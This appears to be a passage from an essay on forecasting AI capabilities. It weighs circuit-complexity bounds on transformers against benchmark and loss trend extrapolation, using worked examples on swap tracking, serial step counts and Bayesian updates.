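Learning failures are the easiest to misread, and researchers still mistake them for limits on what a model can represent. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters that split products such as 983 × 43 into simple parts. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right but failed when it had to add as many as nine terms at once. The paper concludes that such a sum exceeds what six layers can represent.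 But adding nine numbers in pairs takes only four rounds, and the failure doesn't show that six layers are too few. Training may not have found the right weights. The model could already add two numbers almost perfectly, so an obvious remedy would be to let it write a running total.

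## Turning a bound into a forecast

Most of the failed forecasts started from a sound theorem or a real test result, and the error came in applying it to the systems people use. A forecaster can catch such errors by working through seven questions.

1. What system is the forecast about? A model that answers in one pass, a model that writes intermediate steps and a model that runs programs have different limits.
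2. What exactly is the problem, and what is its size n? "Planning" has no complexity class until someone specifies the inputs and what grows.
3. Which class is the problem in, and which conjecture does the exclusion need?
4. Which values of n matter in use?
5. At those values, how many steps have to happen one after another, and how many can the system do?
6. Have similar models learned the task from realistic training?
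7. How long will leading systems keep the architecture that the theorem covers?

An early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if the system can run programs and a short program solves the problem, the TC0 bound is irrelevant to the forecast.

### Two hundred swaps in one pass

One possible forecast is that no model will be able to report the order of five objects after 200 random swaps without writing any steps. The model answers in a single pass, the problem is complete for NC1, and ruling out a solution requires assuming only that TC0 ≠ NC1. A forecaster who stopped after the third question would therefore consider the forecast safe.

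The theorem rules out only a model that succeeds at every length, and here n is 200. Merging the swaps in pairs takes eight rounds. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 4 × 8 + 5 = 37 layers are enough, and some models have 80. Their fit to small trained models gives a lower figure, about 21 layers.

The evidence on learning is much less favourable. Those small models were trained only on shuffles, with the right answer supplied at every position. Without written steps, Qwen3-32B was almost never right after only four rotations of an object. A general model given 200 swaps today would probably do little better than guessing. A guess is right 1 time in 60, because an even number of swaps can produce only half of the 120 orders.

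So the forecast may well come true for a few years, but not because of the circuit bound. A developer could end the failure by adding long shuffles to the training data. One-pass reasoning is also improving without such targeted work. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower loss in the base model and some architecture changes both improve reasoning without written steps. The forecaster mostly has to judge whether anyone will want this ability enough to train for it.

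At a billion swaps, the same formula gives 125 layers, but the prompt would be at least a billion tokens long, so the model would probably reach its context limit before its depth limit.

### A million dependent steps

Now suppose that a model has to simulate a program with a million steps, each of which uses the result of the step before. The model may write as much as it likes, and t tokens are enough for t steps of a Turing machine, so expressivity is no obstacle. The forecaster can turn to the time it takes:

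time = steps × tokens per step / tokens per second

The speeds in the table are assumptions about a single chain of thought.

| Tokens per step | At 100 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 | 12 days | 28 hours |

Running more copies of the model does not shorten these times, because a model cannot start on a token before it has chosen the previous one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses Sudoku as an example. A thousand easy puzzles may take as much computation as one very hard puzzle. A thousand processors can split up the easy puzzles, but they can't split up the hard one in the same way because each blank depends on others.

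Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a job takes ten hours and 2.8 of them are a single chain of dependent steps, even unlimited parallel hardware can't cut the total below 2.8 hours. Hardware that completes each pass sooner does help, and the paper recommends investing in it, citing Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, which have very high memory bandwidth.

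The table's figures are minimum delays only for a model that writes down every step. One pass can fit more than one step, so the theoretical minimum is much lower for a model that uses a pass's full capacity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that a pass of Gemma 3 27B contains at most 11,662 operations in a row. If the program needs a million such operations in a row, the model needs at least 1,000,000 / 11,662, or about 86, passes, which take less than a second at 100 tokens per second. A trained model's delay lies somewhere between that minimum and the table's figures, depending on how much of the program it learns to do per token.

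Nobody can prove that a particular program needs to run its million steps one after another. The conjecture that P ≠ NC, if true, rules out only parallel methods whose time grows as a power of log n. It would still allow a method that took √n rounds, which is a thousand rounds for a million steps.

A model that can write and run code can avoid much of this delay. The model takes perhaps three seconds to write 300 tokens of code, and an ordinary processor that does a billion simple steps per second then finishes the program in a thousandth of a second. The delay therefore matters mainly when each step needs the model's own judgement. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each dependent on the outcome of the last, and writes 2,000 tokens per decision will take about 5.6 hours at 100 tokens per second.

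That is not slow by human standards. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In 16 hours, one chain at 100 tokens per second can produce 5.8 million tokens.

### A proof of an open conjecture

The questions are of little use for forecasting whether AI will prove a particular open conjecture. A single conjecture has no input size n that can grow, and if a proof exists, a program can solve the problem just by printing it. Even if short proofs are hard to find in general, this one may not be.

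Counting steps doesn't help much either. If the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis averages ten tokens per line, a single chain at 100 tokens per second would need about 20 days just to write it out. A thousand copies of the model, each writing separate lemmas, could do it in 28 minutes if the lemmas divided evenly. The minimum delay depends on the longest series of ideas in which each needs the one before, and nobody knows how long that series is until someone has found the proof.

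The record of recent models is more informative than the circuit classes because it gives forecasters a measure to track. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes tracking progress by log-perplexity, another name for loss. He reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76 on OpenAI's main test set, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This is a rough guide based on very few models, and it does not identify which conjectures will be resolved.

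### How far a bound should move a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast should change when a theorist proves that a task lies outside TC0. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of being able to do a certain kind of task by 2030 if no bound applies. A bound makes success impossible only if it covers both the deployed system and the cases that matter. Let a be the probability that it covers the system, and c the probability that it covers the cases given that it covers the system.

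Imagine 1,000 such tasks, of which 100 are outside TC0, and let a and c both be 50%. Of the 900 tasks inside TC0, 540 succeed. Of the 100 outside it, the bound blocks a quarter, and 60% of the remaining 75, or 45 tasks, succeed. That makes 585 successes, of which 45 are outside TC0. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | outside TC0) = P(outside TC0 | success) × P(success) / P(outside TC0)

= (45/585) × 0.585 / 0.1 = 0.45

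In general, the result is 60% × (1 − ac). The table shows how quickly the effect disappears.

| Bound covers the system (a) | Bound covers the cases (c) | Chance of success | Fall from 60%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 90% | 90% | 11% | 49 |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 15 |
| 20% | 20% | 57.6% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5% | 59.85% | 0.15 |

Halving both chances cuts the effect to a quarter. For the 200 swaps, a is 100% because the question specifies a single pass, but c is close to zero. For the program with a million steps, a is zero.

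Doubt about the conjecture matters much less. If the chance that TC0 ≠ NC1 were 98%, the 15-point fall in the third row would become 14.7 points. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent estimating how people will use the system and how large their problems will be.

Test results can replace some of the invented figures. In Altabaa and colleagues' test at a single length, small transformers failed 11 tasks. C-RASP theory had predicted that 10 of these would be hard, along with 2 of the 8 tasks that proved easy. A prediction of "hard" multiplies the odds of failure by (10/11) / (2/8), or about 3.6, which would raise a 50% chance of failure to 78%. For the language models, the factor is only (11/15) / (1/2), or about 1.5, which would raise 50% to 59%. Only two tasks were easy for the language models, so one different result would change that factor a lot.

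### How long an architecture-based forecast lasts

A theorem about fixed-depth transformers will stay true, but it stops being useful for forecasting when developers build something else. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan is right about algorithmic progress, a forecast that varies only computation and holds methods constant leaves out the largest source of progress.

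That doesn't mean architectures change quickly. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data. It also includes better training, and Kaplan's figures show how much that can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the article, lists losses on OpenAI's test set alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

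| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Both score far higher than GPT-4o, though their base models predict text about as well as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. These results don't contradict any theorem about what a transformer can compute in a single pass. But a forecaster who expected products to stay within the one-pass limit would have been wrong, because the products began using many passes to reach an answer.

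Changes to the architecture itself are slower and easier to see coming. OpenAI used looped layers for part of GPT-6 Astra, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer, published in 2018, eight years before the design reached a flagship product. A forecaster can search the literature for designs that might replace the transformer and check which complexity class each belongs to.

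Some replacements would leave the bound in place, including looping the layers a fixed number of times and diffusion, in which a model starts from noise and refines its output over many steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves that a diffusion model stays in TC0, even with infinitely many steps, if the network it applies at each step is in TC0. Recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues would lift the bound if TC0 ≠ NC1. Letting the number of loops grow with the input would also lift it.

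A bound has less effect on a long-range forecast because leading systems may move to a design outside the theorem. If the chance of that is 10% each year (again an invented figure), the chance that the theorem still covers them after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the third row of the Bayesian table, a would then fall from 50% to about 30%, and the effect of the bound from 15 points to 9.

Faster research would make the forecast go out of date sooner. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to a METR analysis that AP (2026) reported in November. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If architectural change also came twice as fast, five years would bring ten years' worth of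 change, and the chance that the theorem still applied would be 35%. The effect of the bound would then be about 5 points.

Limits that apply to every efficient program, such as those that follow from P ≠ NP, do not become outdated in this way. But they are less informative to a forecaster, because they apply equally to any system that might replace the transformer.

### Step counts and trend lines

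The best reason to use bounds in forecasting is that they cover quantities that capability trends leave out. A forecaster might use a benchmark trend to estimate when agents will handle a thousand dependent decisions, but not to determine whether ten times as much hardware would make them finish sooner. Counting the serial steps answers that second question and can help buyers decide whether to get more chips or faster ones.

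The theory was also a useful guide to the direction of progress. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can compute more when it writes out intermediate steps, and reasoning models became the main route to better performance the following year. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks long chains of thought probably sped up the growth of general capabilities. He adds that some models now keep improving when they get more computation for a task than they ever had in training. If that continues, time and token budgets will limit more tasks, and step counts will matter more. But forecasters could not have used the theorem to predict when any of this would happen or how well the training would work.

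Trend extrapolation gives dates, and it covers whatever mix of training, written steps and tools developers use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale without assuming how capabilities grow with time or computation, then uses that scale to forecast. This approach can detect rapid changes that the theorems don't predict. In one example from Anthropic, AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

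Trends also break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. A forecaster who extended the old trend from that point would have expected progress that took about one year to take two. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the break came from OpenAI's models alone, and that Anthropic's trend had a similar break in late 2025. Both breaks may reflect the companies' adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times.

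The trend in loss has been no steadier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Over the next nine months, the old trend implies a fall of less than 0.02, and the new one implies about 0.12. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index, so the relationship between loss and capability also changed.

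Even the choice of scale is disputable. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A straight line on such a scale need not mean that ability grows steadily in any other sense.

These weaknesses are serious, but trend forecasts have erred differently from architectural ones. Trend forecasters in early 2024 expected progress to continue but misjudged its speed, whereas forecasters who read the bounds as ceilings expected progress to stop on tasks that later systems could do. Trends have the better record for predicting when a capability will arrive.

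One forecast can still use both methods. For the agent with a thousand dependent decisions, a trend in success rates better predicts whether its decisions will be good enough in 2028. The step count then gives the waiting time, which is 5.6 hours at 100 tokens per second. Ten times as many chips would not shorten the wait unless they also produced each token faster.
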